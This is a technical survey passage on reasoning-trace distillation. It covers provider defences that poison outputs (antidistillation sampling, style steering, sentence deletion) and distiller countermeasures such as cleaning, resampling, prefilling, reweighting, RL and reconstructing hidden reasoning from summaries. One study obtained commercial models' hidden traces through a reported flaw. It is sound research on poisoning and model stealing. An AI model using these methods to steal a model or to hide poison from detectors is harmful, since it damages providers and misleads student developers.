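Libon and colleagues tested repair against antidistillation sampling with the 5,231 GSM8K prompts and the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models described earlier. They focused on five poisoning strengths, from λ = 0.0553 to λ = 0.107, at which the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. At the strong end of this range, the poison cut the passive student's accuracy by roughly 40%.

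Their main repair deletes repetitions. A script goes over each trace three times and reduces any run of five or more identical characters to one. It also removes consecutive duplicate lines and collapses repeated sequences of up to six tokens. It needs no extra calls to the teacher or knowledge of the defence.

For example, on the problem about the man and his dog at λ = 0.0868, the teacher wrote the correct steps and reached 72 minutes, then added the fragment "Palest" and a long column of "xD". The script removed the column and left the reasoning intact. It also left "Palest", now stuck to the man's name, because the script removes repetitions and the word appeared only once.

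This imperfect repair recovered much of the lost accuracy. At the higher strengths, a passive student had scored below the untrained model, but after the deletions the student finished above its untrained score at all five strengths. Libon and colleagues present most of these results as charts without exact scores, so the gain at each strength is known only roughly.

The contrast with filtering is striking because Allouah and colleagues used the same three models and a strength of 0.055. Filtering discards the correct solution along with the gibberish that follows it, while repair keeps the solution. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap, though the two experiments weren't designed to be compared.

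Libon and colleagues also compared several other treatments, with each prompt asked only once:

| Treatment | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Delete repetitions, then have GPT-4o mini pick out noisy tokens to delete | Student loses about as much accuracy as the teacher |
| Have the student model rewrite each trace, guided by two examples | Similar at strengths that keep the teacher useful |
| Delete repetitions, then insert phrases such as "wait" and "let me think" | Little better than deleting repetitions alone |
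| Delete repetitions, then delete high-perplexity tokens | Worse than deleting repetitions alone |
| Discard traces with wrong answers | Marginal gain |

After GPT-4o mini cleaned the poisoned outputs, the defence no longer harmed the student more than it harmed customers. GPT-4o mini can solve school arithmetic itself, so a free rewrite could have improved the student by supplying new reasoning. The researchers therefore allowed it only to delete tokens. They also used the student model as a rewriter because it couldn't add anything the distiller didn't already have. These restrictions make the results good evidence that useful reasoning had survived in the poisoned text.

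### When cleaning removes useful content

The perplexity treatment can remove useful words and leave irrelevant ones. One problem was to find how many of 175 tennis balls a player named Ralph failed to hit. The poisoned trace contained a solution followed by a complaint about the winter in Wisconsin. The treatment removed the subject and verb from the opening sentence, leaving only "with 175 tennis balls", and deleted "Therefore" from the conclusion, but it kept much of the passage about Wisconsin. That passage was irrelevant but fairly ordinary English, and a test for surprising words doesn't measure whether a sentence helps to solve the problem.

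Paraphrasing can also backfire. Ma and colleagues ran their rewritten traces through Parrot, a program that rephrases individual sentences, before training a student on them. The student did even worse than one trained on the unparaphrased traces. The researchers suggest that Parrot destroyed what remained of the traces' structure. This is evidence against Parrot as a cleaning tool, but only weak evidence that the defence would survive a better one. If the traces were as short as those in the public release, Parrot had almost no text to rephrase.

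Discarding the reasoning and training on the answers alone does not help either. In five of the six comparisons by Ma and colleagues, this gave a lower score than training on the rewritten traces.

A distiller that tests each cleaned version on held-out problems will notice such damage, and it still has the original text.

### Asking again

Repair can't correct a wrong solution, but resubmitting the prompt might produce a right one. Libon and colleagues had the distiller resubmit a prompt whenever the answer was wrong, up to a fixed number of times, and then delete repetitions as before.

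When the total number of calls stayed the same, allowing one, two or three repeats per prompt produced much the same student as allowing none. Each repeat used a call that could have gone to a new question, so the distiller ended up with fewer but more accurate traces.

The result changed when they raised the query budget and kept the same 5,231 prompts. They tested budgets of up to 20,924 calls, four times the number of prompts, with at most two repeats for each wrong answer before moving on. Student accuracy rose with the budget. At the defence's three weakest strengths, making twice as many calls as prompts almost completely cancelled it, meaning that the student nearly matched the raised-temperature baseline at the same teacher accuracy. Raising the temperature hardly hurts a student in this range, so a student that matches the baseline has lost very little to the poison.

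Most of the traces that started out wrong became correct within two further attempts. When the poisoning was much stronger, the teacher itself was nearly useless and extra attempts stopped helping.

The matched-utility budget allows the distiller as many calls as honest customers need to get correct answers, since the provider can't ban a level of repetition that its own defence makes necessary. If the poisoned teacher answers prompt i correctly with probability pᵢ on each attempt, a customer who keeps asking until the answer is right needs 1/pᵢ attempts on average. Over D prompts, the budget is

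$$Q_{\text{matched}}=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Hard questions raise this total more than the teacher's average accuracy suggests. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on every question, the customer needs an average of 1.43 attempts per question. If it is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% on the other half, its average accuracy is still 70%, but the customer needs an average of 1.64 attempts, or about 8,560 calls for 5,231 prompts.

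Some questions may never get a correct answer, which would make the total infinite, so Libon and colleagues counted only prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts. These were more than 90% of the prompts in this range, but leaving out the rest meant the budget was underestimated. The underestimated budget was still enough for near-complete recovery at the higher strengths, although they interpolated this result from the budgets they had tested instead of running it directly.

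They also checked whether repeating questions helps a distiller even when the teacher's outputs aren't poisoned. With the high-temperature teacher, repeating questions within the same budget left the student almost unchanged. The gains against antidistillation sampling therefore came from undoing the poison.

One weakness in the argument is that customers often can't tell when an answer is wrong, so they may retry less often than the formula assumes. The distiller in this experiment could check every response against GSM8K's published solutions, but a customer who already knew the answer to an arithmetic problem would have little reason to ask. A provider might also notice an account that repeats exactly the questions the teacher got wrong, though a distiller can spread its repeats over many accounts. The provider would also be uncomfortably reliant on customers not noticing that the service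 had become worse.

### Choosing the first word

Libon and colleagues also tested prefilling every response with the word "First". At the same query budget, this raised the student's accuracy by about five points. With the larger budgets, the student recovered almost completely at all five strengths.

The method works because antidistillation sampling has most influence where the teacher's next token is uncertain. Suppose two candidate tokens have penalty terms of −1 and 1, at λ = 1. If the teacher gives the first token a probability of 60%, the adjustment lowers it to 17%. If the teacher gives it 99%, the adjustment lowers it only to 93%. The start of a response is highly uncertain because a solution can open in many ways, and a strange opening makes the next words less certain too. With a sensible first word in place, the teacher's later tokens were more certain, and the poison changed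 the most likely token less often.

In one example, a woman with a $200 budget spends $143 on clothes, buys a pair of shoes and has $16 left. The poisoned teacher added up the clothes incorrectly and priced the shoes at $129. When its response had to start with "First", it correctly priced them at $41. The name "Werner" still appeared in odd places, but the steps were sound.

A provider can block this by not offering prefill. Libon and colleagues expect that other controls which make the teacher more certain would also weaken the poison, though they didn't test any. For instance, a distiller could ask for a rigid format in the prompt, but the effect might be smaller because this wouldn't guarantee the first token.

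### Poison in the writing style

Repetition and stray words are faults of particular methods. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried to avoid them with style steering, which shifts the teacher's internal state while it writes. They used four styles:

- Scratchpad: terse, informal notes.
- Distractor: a digression on an unrelated subject before the solution.
- Dead end: a wrong approach that the teacher then abandons.
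- Jargon: dense technical vocabulary.

To build each style, they collected plain and styled responses from the teacher to the same 200 problems. They averaged the model's internal activations over each response and took the mean difference between the two kinds. This gives a direction v̂, scaled to length 1, that corresponds to the style. While the teacher generates a response, the provider adds the direction to its state xₜ at chosen layers:

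$$\tilde{x}_t=x_t+\alpha\,\lVert x_t\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

The coefficient α was between 0.03 and 0.1, so each addition was 3 to 10% as long as the state. The steering stopped after 50 to 150 tokens, which let the teacher return to the problem and finish it. Without this limit, the teacher could keep generating text in the distractor style and never reach an answer.

The defence is meant for accounts the provider already suspects, and it picks a style at random for each request. With all four styles mixed, GSM8K scores fell by 9% to just over 11% for three of the four students, and by 6 to 7% for the strongest, Qwen3-8B. Individual styles could do more harm than the mix. The distractor style alone lowered a Qwen2.5-3B student's score by up to 32%, even though the teacher was more accurate in this style than in any other.

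Tests for loops and foreign scripts would miss nearly all of this poison, so Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried two kinds of rewriting against it. DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that works on whole paragraphs, changed words and reordered sentences but left the students about as weak as before. This makes sense, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the digressions in the original text.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, removed the defence by rewriting the traces. The instruction was to preserve the facts, calculations and order of steps, delete anything irrelevant and use a plain, consistent tone. It didn't mention the four styles. For a problem about a restaurant bill, the rewrites of all four styles contained the same sound calculation, adding $80 for the main courses, $10 for a starter and an $18 tip to get $108. The rewritten distractor, dead-end and jargon traces were especially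 good training data because the originals were longer and gave the rewriter more detail to keep.

Some of that benefit may have come from the rewriter's own ability, however, because it is slightly larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher and can solve many of these problems without help. It was instructed not to recompute anything, but the experiment didn't include a check that it complied. A distiller copying a frontier model would want reasoning that its own rewriter couldn't produce. That rewriter could probably still delete an irrelevant digression easily, but it might struggle to tell a subtle false start from a correct step. A test with a rewriter much weaker than the teacher would show how much of the recovery depends on the rewriter's own ability.

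The simplest countermeasure would be to ask the teacher to write plainly. This request cancelled the jargon style when the provider had imposed it through a written instruction. In the published example, the request failed when the provider used steering instead, but the steered text was almost unreadable, which would be a serious problem if the account belonged to a genuine customer.

### Tasks without an answer key

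The strongest evidence for cleaning comes from one defence, antidistillation sampling, with a small teacher, a smaller student and a benchmark with a known answer to every question. A much more capable teacher might produce fewer obvious faults at the same loss of accuracy, which would leave less for a simple script to delete. It might also put more probability on a single next word, which would make it harder for the poison to change the output. These experiments tested neither possibility.

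Asking again depends most on having an answer key. For code, the distiller can run test cases, as Jiang suggests. For legal advice or an essay, it would need another model to judge which response is better, and the judge's errors would limit the gain. Rewriting and deleting repetitions don't need an answer key, so they should carry over more easily to such tasks.

Libon and colleagues also left out services that summarise the reasoning before showing it to the user. Summarising would probably remove much of the gibberish that the distiller would otherwise have to clean out, but also some of the detail that makes a trace worth copying.

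## Training methods that recover from poisoning

Instead of cleaning the text before training, a distiller can change the training itself. It can weight each trace by how much it helps the student, or train on all the traces and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Neither approach requires the distiller to know which traces the provider poisoned.

### Weighting traces by their usefulness

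In the minimax game that Allouah and colleagues set up, everything depends on v(x, y), the value of a response to the student. The version they use for the distiller is

$$v(x,y)=-\big\langle \nabla L(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big\rangle.$$

L(θ) is the student's loss on the task the distiller wants it to learn, for example on held-out problems with trustworthy solutions. The value is positive if a small training step on the response would lower that loss, and negative if it would raise it.

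Antidistillation sampling uses this inner product, with the opposite sign, to choose harmful tokens. The distiller uses it to find helpful text and has better information than the provider, because it computes the value on the real student and can recompute it as the student's weights change, while the provider relies on a fixed proxy.

The distiller looks for the mix of released responses with the highest average value that its adaptation budget, ρ, allows. Its best response is

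$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}.$$

The sharpness η sets how strongly the distiller favours useful responses. It is zero for a passive distiller and grows with ρ. The exponential comes from measuring distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single prompt, the trade-off between value and distance can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v]-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}})=C-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*}),$$

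where C doesn't depend on the distiller's choice of π. The divergence on the right is zero when π equals π*_eff and positive otherwise, so no other mix does better.

Suppose two equally common traces have values of 1 and −1. At η = 1, their weights are proportional to e¹ = 2.72 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, or 0.88 and 0.12 after rescaling. This raises the average value of the training data from 0 to 0.76. The new mix diverges from the old one by about 0.33, so this is the highest average that a distiller with ρ = 0.33 can reach. At η = 0.5, the sharpness used in the experiments, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

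During training, the distiller scores the traces in each small batch and weights each one by its score. A trace with the working for how far a man drove in nine years gets a high weight, and one that repeats the word "raiding" for most of its length gets a low one. The weights are relative to the rest of the batch, so in a batch of bad traces the least bad one still has the most influence.

### The provider's best response

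The provider's problem is the mirror image. It wants the lowest average value that its fidelity budget, ε, allows. Releasing text that the undefended teacher (π_ref) would almost never write uses up this budget fastest. For a fixed value function, the provider's best response is

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}.$$

If the undefended teacher generated the two traces above equally often, at λ = 1 the provider would release the useful one 12% of the time.

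Combining the two formulas shows a weakness in this kind of defence, which makes useful responses rarer but doesn't remove them. A distiller that reweighted the released responses with the same value function would train on a distribution proportional to π_ref·e^((η−λ)v). At η = λ the exponentials cancel, leaving the undefended teacher's distribution. The cancellation can't be exact in practice, because the two sides compute value on different models and the distiller has only a sample of responses, often one per prompt. The distiller can't give weight to a good response that the teacher never wrote.

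A provider that expected the student to reweight would choose a different strategy. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies. In the usual case, the provider's strategy minimises the average of log Σ π_rel·e^(ηv), in which a rare but very useful response counts heavily. Both defences they tested instead follow the simpler rule above, which treats the student as fixed, so the experiments don't show how well a defence designed for a reweighting student could do.

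With the gradient-based value, the provider's rule becomes the one that antidistillation sampling approximates, which is slow to run. Product-of-experts sampling replaces it with a cheaper guess, that a response is valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than a proxy student does:

$$v(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{stu}}(y\mid x)}$$

Substituting this into the provider's best response gives

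$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{stu}}}\right)^{-\lambda}=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\lambda},$$

which still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from multiplying the two models' probabilities together. Sampling whole responses from this product is infeasible, so the provider applies it one token at a time, with a mixing weight γ in place of λ.

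Suppose the teacher gives a sound next step a probability of 80%, a weaker one 19.9% and a stray word 0.1%, and the proxy gives them 40%, 59.9% and 0.1%. With γ = 0.65, the mixture gives them about 56%, 44% and 0.1%. The sound step has become less likely, but the stray word is as rare as before because both models give it a low probability, a safeguard that antidistillation sampling lacks.

### Results against a reweighting student

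The experiments used the same DeepSeek teacher, Qwen proxy and Llama student as the filtering test. Allouah and colleagues chose strengths at which the two defences reduced the teacher's accuracy by similar amounts, and averaged the results over three runs.

| | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Reweighting student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| No defence | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
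| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| **MATH** | | | | |
| No defence | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| Product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by about 23 points, but lowered the accuracy of the student that reweighted its traces by only 5. The teacher also lost 5 points, so the defence reduced accuracy for customers as much as for the distiller who reweighted. Reweighting made almost no difference to students of the undefended teacher, which suggests that the gain came from undoing the poison and not from better training in general.

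The reweighting student recovered about three quarters of the performance it lost to antidistillation sampling and a little over half of what it lost to product-of-experts sampling. Product-of-experts sampling therefore looks slightly better against this distiller, though the two-point difference is within the margin of error. It also takes much less compute to run.

The MATH results point in the same direction but are harder to interpret, because the passive student's score under product-of-experts sampling has a standard error of almost three points and even a clean teacher only brings the student to 15%. They are also slightly more favourable to the provider, because antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by only 0.6 points and the reweighting student still ended about two points short. A provider might accept the teacher's loss of accuracy, but probably not responses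 that take almost four times as long to generate.

Reweighting also worked far better than filtering. In the filtering test described earlier, the student that reweighted all the traces scored 51% against antidistillation sampling and 49% against product-of-experts sampling, while the passive student scored 35% and 37% after filtering. Rules about loops and foreign scripts must therefore miss much of the difference between good and bad traces. Reweighting needs no new calls to the teacher, and a distiller could combine it with deleting repetitions or asking the teacher again, though these experiments didn't test that.

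Product-of-experts sampling also keeps the reasoning more readable than antidistillation sampling does. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate traces from 1 to 5 by whether a reader could identify and check each step, and the product-of-experts traces received more high ratings. Blind human ratings of 30 traces agreed fairly well with the model's. The product-of-experts traces are often shorter than the originals and sometimes solve the problem differently. In one problem, f(xy) = f(x)/y for all positive numbers, f(30) = 20, and the task is to find f(40). The undefended teacher first derived a general formula for f, while the defended one put x = 30 and y = 4/3 into the equation and got 15 directly.

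A final test replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half its size. At the old strength, antidistillation sampling now cut the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to 21%. With the strength retuned, the teacher scored 82%, the passive student 40% and the reweighting student 52%. The gap between the two students therefore doesn't depend on one proxy. A provider that changes its proxy would have to retune the defence before deploying it.

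### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Reweighting still trains the student only on the teacher's text, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. A habit picked up from poisoned text, such as drifting into repetition, should therefore fade if it leads to wrong answers. But the student must already get some answers right, or there is nothing to reward.

To test whether distillation is worth the effort, Javaheri and colleagues trained several base models on the same questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning and by both. The smallest student learned from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the others learned from one with 14 billion. The scores are averages over GSM8K and two tests of competition mathematics, Minerva Math and MATH500.

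| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning gave the best result for every student, which supports the claim that a capable distiller would not stop after fine-tuning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding distillation raised the Llama and Gemma students' scores by six or seven points, but the Qwen students' scores by only about one point or less.

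They then poisoned the traces with antidistillation sampling. For the smallest student, the low, mild and high poisoning levels cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They also tested the low and mild levels on the Llama student, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and harder training questions.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | Then reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, distilled | Then reinforcement learning |
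|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poison | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild poison | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High poison | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |
| No distillation | – | 40.3% | – | 24.3% |

For the Qwen student, the damage from low and mild poison disappeared. The damage from high poison shrank from 25 points to about 6, mostly on the competition problems. On GSM8K, this student finished within half a point of the clean one. Javaheri and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to a very bad teacher, which is reasonable because the teacher had lost 86% of its accuracy, too much for any provider to sell it as a service.

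However, the clean traces had hardly helped the Qwen student either. It scored 40.6% with them and 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone. Another run with clean traces finished at 41.6%, so differences of a point don't mean much. The average scores therefore don't show whether reinforcement learning repairs the effects of poison or makes the earlier fine-tuning irrelevant. Distillation did help slightly on Minerva Math, where the clean, low and mild students all scored about 39%, against 37% without distillation. In other tests, Javaheri and colleagues found that their Qwen2.5 students reached the same final performance whether or not distillation had come first.

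The Llama student is a better test because clean traces did help it, and the defence still worked. After distillation, the student trained on low-poison traces scored only 1.4 points below the one trained on clean traces, but the gap grew to 5.6 points after reinforcement learning. Both poisoned students finished below the score for reinforcement learning alone, so this distiller would have done better to discard the traces. That comparison is a little uncertain, because the score for reinforcement learning alone is identical to one from training on easier questions and may come from the same run. The comparison with clean traces doesn't have this problem.

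Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling can work in some cases, but suggest that the Llama student may just have had a worse teacher. A comparison with an unpoisoned teacher of equal accuracy, such as one sampled at a higher temperature, would settle this, but they didn't include one. They also point out that the provider had to give up at least 10% of its teacher's accuracy to get any effect. This is a fair objection to deploying the defence, but it is different from the claim in their title that defences "easily break". Judging by these two students, reinforcement learning can remove the effect of poison or make it worse.

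### Measuring what the student could learn next

A student's accuracy just after distillation may be a poor guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends testing what the student can solve in many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

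$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A student that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward that success and make it more common, but if the student's success rate is zero, there is no success to reward.

Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation improved pass@k more at high k. They argue that fine-tuning heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over many kinds of solution, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty, so it can concentrate on a few solutions that already work.

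This may also explain the mixed results on poison. A student trained on poisoned traces has to give some probability to the nonsense as well as to the reasoning. If it has also learned new ways to solve problems, reinforcement learning can remove the nonsense and keep those methods. If the poison has prevented it from learning them, reinforcement learning starts with a weaker model and the gap can widen. Measuring pass@k for the poisoned students would test this explanation, but the published scores cover only single attempts.

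### Summarised reasoning as a defence

Commercial services such as Claude, GPT and Gemini already protect their reasoning by returning only a summary of it with the final answer. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a small language model could expand the summary and answer into worked solutions good enough to train a student model on. These solutions can differ from the hidden reasoning as long as they teach the student equally well.

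They first used an open teacher, whose full traces were available for comparison, and a Llama-3.2-3B student. These are the scores after reinforcement learning:

| Distillation data | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

On the competition problems, distilling from the expanded summaries worked as well as distilling from the full traces. On GSM8K it scored 12 points lower, which was worse than no distillation. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, with harder questions, closed the GSM8K gap but put the summaries about two points behind on the other tests. Summarising therefore hurt this distiller, but less than it had appeared from its scores before reinforcement learning.

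Solutions that the small model wrote without seeing the summaries gave the student no benefit after reinforcement learning, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. Training directly on the summaries gave no lasting benefit either, so the student apparently needed both the teacher's ideas and solutions that worked them out in full.

The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Javaheri and colleagues obtained these models' hidden traces for comparison through a weakness they had reported to the providers. Students trained on full traces averaged about 29% after reinforcement learning, and those trained on expanded summaries did about as well. But the questions were easy for these teachers. Claude's hidden reasoning had a median length of only 175 tokens, so a summary could leave out little. A summary could omit much more on a problem that takes thousands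 of tokens of reasoning.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, used an open reasoning model with visible traces to train a second model to reconstruct long reasoning traces from a question, its answer and a summary. They then applied the second model to the outputs of a stronger teacher. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the real traces averaged 6,131 tokens and the reconstructed ones 4,972. A model without this training, given the same information, wrote only 979 tokens.

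Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that prompting alone is insufficient, which seems to conflict with the success of the simpler method. But they measured how closely the text resembled the hidden trace, while Javaheri and colleagues measured what a student could do after further training. A student may still learn the same way of solving a problem from a short solution that looks nothing like the original.

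Students trained on the reconstructed traces did well even without reinforcement learning. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, a Llama-3.1-8B student scored 52.4% on MATH500, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because the student was already instruction-tuned, and fine-tuning such a model on unsuitable text can make it worse. In the test with DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen student fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on the teacher's answers alone. The reconstruction model behind the Llama result was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's own traces, which a distiller could have used directly.

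The comparison is cleaner for a Qwen2.5-7B student tested on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The student scored 31.6% when trained on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs, and 19.7% when trained on traces from the weak 1.5-billion-parameter model used to train the reconstruction model. The difference suggests that the student learned something from the stronger teacher.

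Students trained on a commercial model's visible output partly learn how to format an answer. When Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the output of three commercial models, its GSM8K score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. The starting score is misleading, because Javaheri and colleagues report both 0.8% and 21.1% for the same model before fine-tuning, in different set-ups. On MATH, where format matters less, the model scored 11.3% after training on bare questions and answers, and between 12.1% and 16.3% after training on the commercial models' output.

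In OpenAI's own study, exact traces kept their advantage after further training only at the largest compute budget, which is broadly consistent with these results. This suggests that hidden reasoning may matter more to the distillers with the most compute.

### Larger models and other subjects

All the students that went through both distillation and reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters. A larger student could recover more or less fully than these did. It would solve more problems unaided, so reinforcement learning would have more correct answers to reward and could undo the poison's effects sooner. But a rival laboratory copies a frontier model mainly for the problems its own model can't solve. On those problems the student needs the teacher to provide a first correct solution, and poison that spoils this solution could do lasting harm. The heavily poisoned Qwen student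 fits this pattern, since it recovered on school arithmetic but remained well behind on competition problems.

The student model also needs some minimum ability to start with. Javaheri and colleagues tried to repeat the summary experiments with Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, but both performed too poorly before reinforcement learning to be useful. The reweighting results come from a single 3-billion-parameter student.

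Recovery from poisoning has also been tested only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning, like asking again, needs a way to check answers, and for an essay that means using another model as the grader. Javaheri and colleagues cite reports of distillers using the closed model itself as the grader, which would keep them dependent on a service the provider controls. Reweighting is less restricted because it needs a set of good example responses rather than a way to check new ones. In principle it would work for essays too, but the published tests don't include any.

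The distiller also has to pay for reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues describe as the most compute-intensive stage after a model's initial training. They compared the students' final scores, but not how much reinforcement learning each student needed to reach a given score. A poisoned student that needed twice the training to catch up would cost its owner more. Distillation appeals to rivals largely because it is cheap, so that extra cost could benefit a provider even if the final scores were equal.

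## Making poisoned outputs harder to detect

A provider can respond to filtering and repair by making the poison harder to detect. The outputs must still harm a student while staying close to what the undefended teacher would have written. Outsiders who poison ordinary training data face the same two demands. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for such data, attackers can learn to suppress whatever feature a detector relies on while keeping the harmful effect.

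### Detectability as a constraint

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues write the provider's problem as

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B}\ \inf_{A\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(A(\tilde D);x)\big].$$

D̃ is the set of poisoned traces, and A is the distiller's whole procedure for training a student on them, including any cleaning. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly that student does on a problem x. The distiller picks the procedure from 𝓕, the set available to it, that gives the lowest average loss. The provider picks the traces that make this lowest loss as high as possible.

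Limits on detectability can be included in the definition of 𝓑, the set of trace collections that the provider may release. The provider could require the traces' distribution to stay within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher's normal outputs. It could instead require the traces to pass a particular detector, but this would not guarantee that they pass a different one.

Unlike the usual formula for data poisoning, this one includes no clean traces for the learner to mix in and doesn't assume a known training procedure. It also allows a more flexible distiller than Allouah and colleagues' game, in which the distiller can only reweight what it receives.

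Searching over every possible collection of traces and every training procedure is infeasible, so Hartman and colleagues propose a much simpler method guided by the formula.

### Thought Anchor Removals

Thought Anchor Removals, or TARS, deletes selected sentences from a finished reasoning trace. The idea comes partly from attacks on image classifiers, which can succeed by changing a few well-chosen pixels. The counterpart in a trace is a "thought anchor", a sentence with an unusually large influence on the rest of the trace and the answer. Many anchors are plans or expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

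The method has three steps:

1. Find the teacher's "receiver heads". An attention head is a component that controls which earlier text the model draws on, and a receiver head keeps returning to a few earlier sentences. The provider selects 32 of them once, using 200 sample traces.
2. Run the teacher over each finished trace, and score every sentence by the attention it receives through those heads from text more than four sentences later.
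3. Delete up to k sentences. Expressions of uncertainty go first, then plans, then self-checks, then everything else, with the highest scores first within each group. The statement of the problem and the final answer always stay.

This order protects the calculations, which a reader needs most. But a short trace may contain only a few sentences of doubt, planning or checking, so a large k removes calculations too.

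Hartman and colleagues tested whether students inherit a teacher's anchors by comparing how the two models ranked the sentences of 128 MATH traces. The rank correlation was already 0.70 before distillation and rose only to 0.78 after it, so this is weak evidence that anchors are what a student learns from. However, deleting anchors reportedly harmed a student much more than deleting random sentences.

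The results varied by benchmark and student. With the usual 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher, deleting more sentences lowered the MATH scores of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B. Llama-3.2-1B's score hardly changed, perhaps because it was so low even with clean traces. On MMLU-Pro, TARS didn't weaken any of the three students. With a larger teacher, Gemma-3-12B, TARS did lower the accuracy of a Qwen3-1.7B student on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems.

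### Asking again after deletions

Asking the same question several times works well against antidistillation sampling, so Hartman and colleagues tried it against TARS. The distiller asked each MATH question four times and kept one response. In the first version, it kept the longest correct response, hoping that this one had lost the least. In the second, it preferred long responses against TARS and short ones against antidistillation sampling. It also skipped responses that were unfinished or mostly repetition and removed any remaining loops.

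These are the scores of the Gemma-3-1B student, with ten deletions per trace for TARS:

| Distiller's method | TARS | Antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One response per question | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Longest correct response of four | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| Selection suited to the defence, loops removed | 9.0% | 10.5% |

Asking again didn't help against TARS, probably because the provider deletes ten sentences from every response, so the longest response just had a longer original. The drop to 9.0% may be noise, since each score comes from one training run.

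The student still did slightly better under TARS than under antidistillation sampling when the distiller used its best method against each. TARS resisted these two attacks partly because it had done less damage to begin with. The test didn't include a student trained on clean traces, but *Answer-then-Edit* reports that one scored 17.8% with the same teacher, student model and benchmark. If that figure applies here, ten deletions lowered the student's score by about six points.

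### What the detectability scores measure

Hartman and colleagues compared the edited traces with the originals. The table gives their MATH results for TARS. The perplexity ratio is the edited trace's perplexity divided by the original's. A language model judge also rated each trace from 1 to 5.

| Sentences deleted (at most) | Perplexity ratio | Tokens removed | Judge's rating | Teacher accuracy |
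|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.62 | 54.7% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 142 | 4.34 | 54.7% |
| 10 | 1.46 | 289 | 4.05 | 54.7% |
| 20 | 1.99 | 515 | 3.00 | 54.7% |
| 30 | 2.75 | 690 | 2.56 | 54.7% |

TARS is easier to detect by perplexity than antidistillation sampling, whose perplexity ratio stayed between 1.02 and 1.07 on MATH. At its mildest setting, antidistillation sampling also received a slightly better rating than five deletions (4.44 against 4.34), though it lowered the teacher's accuracy by about a point.

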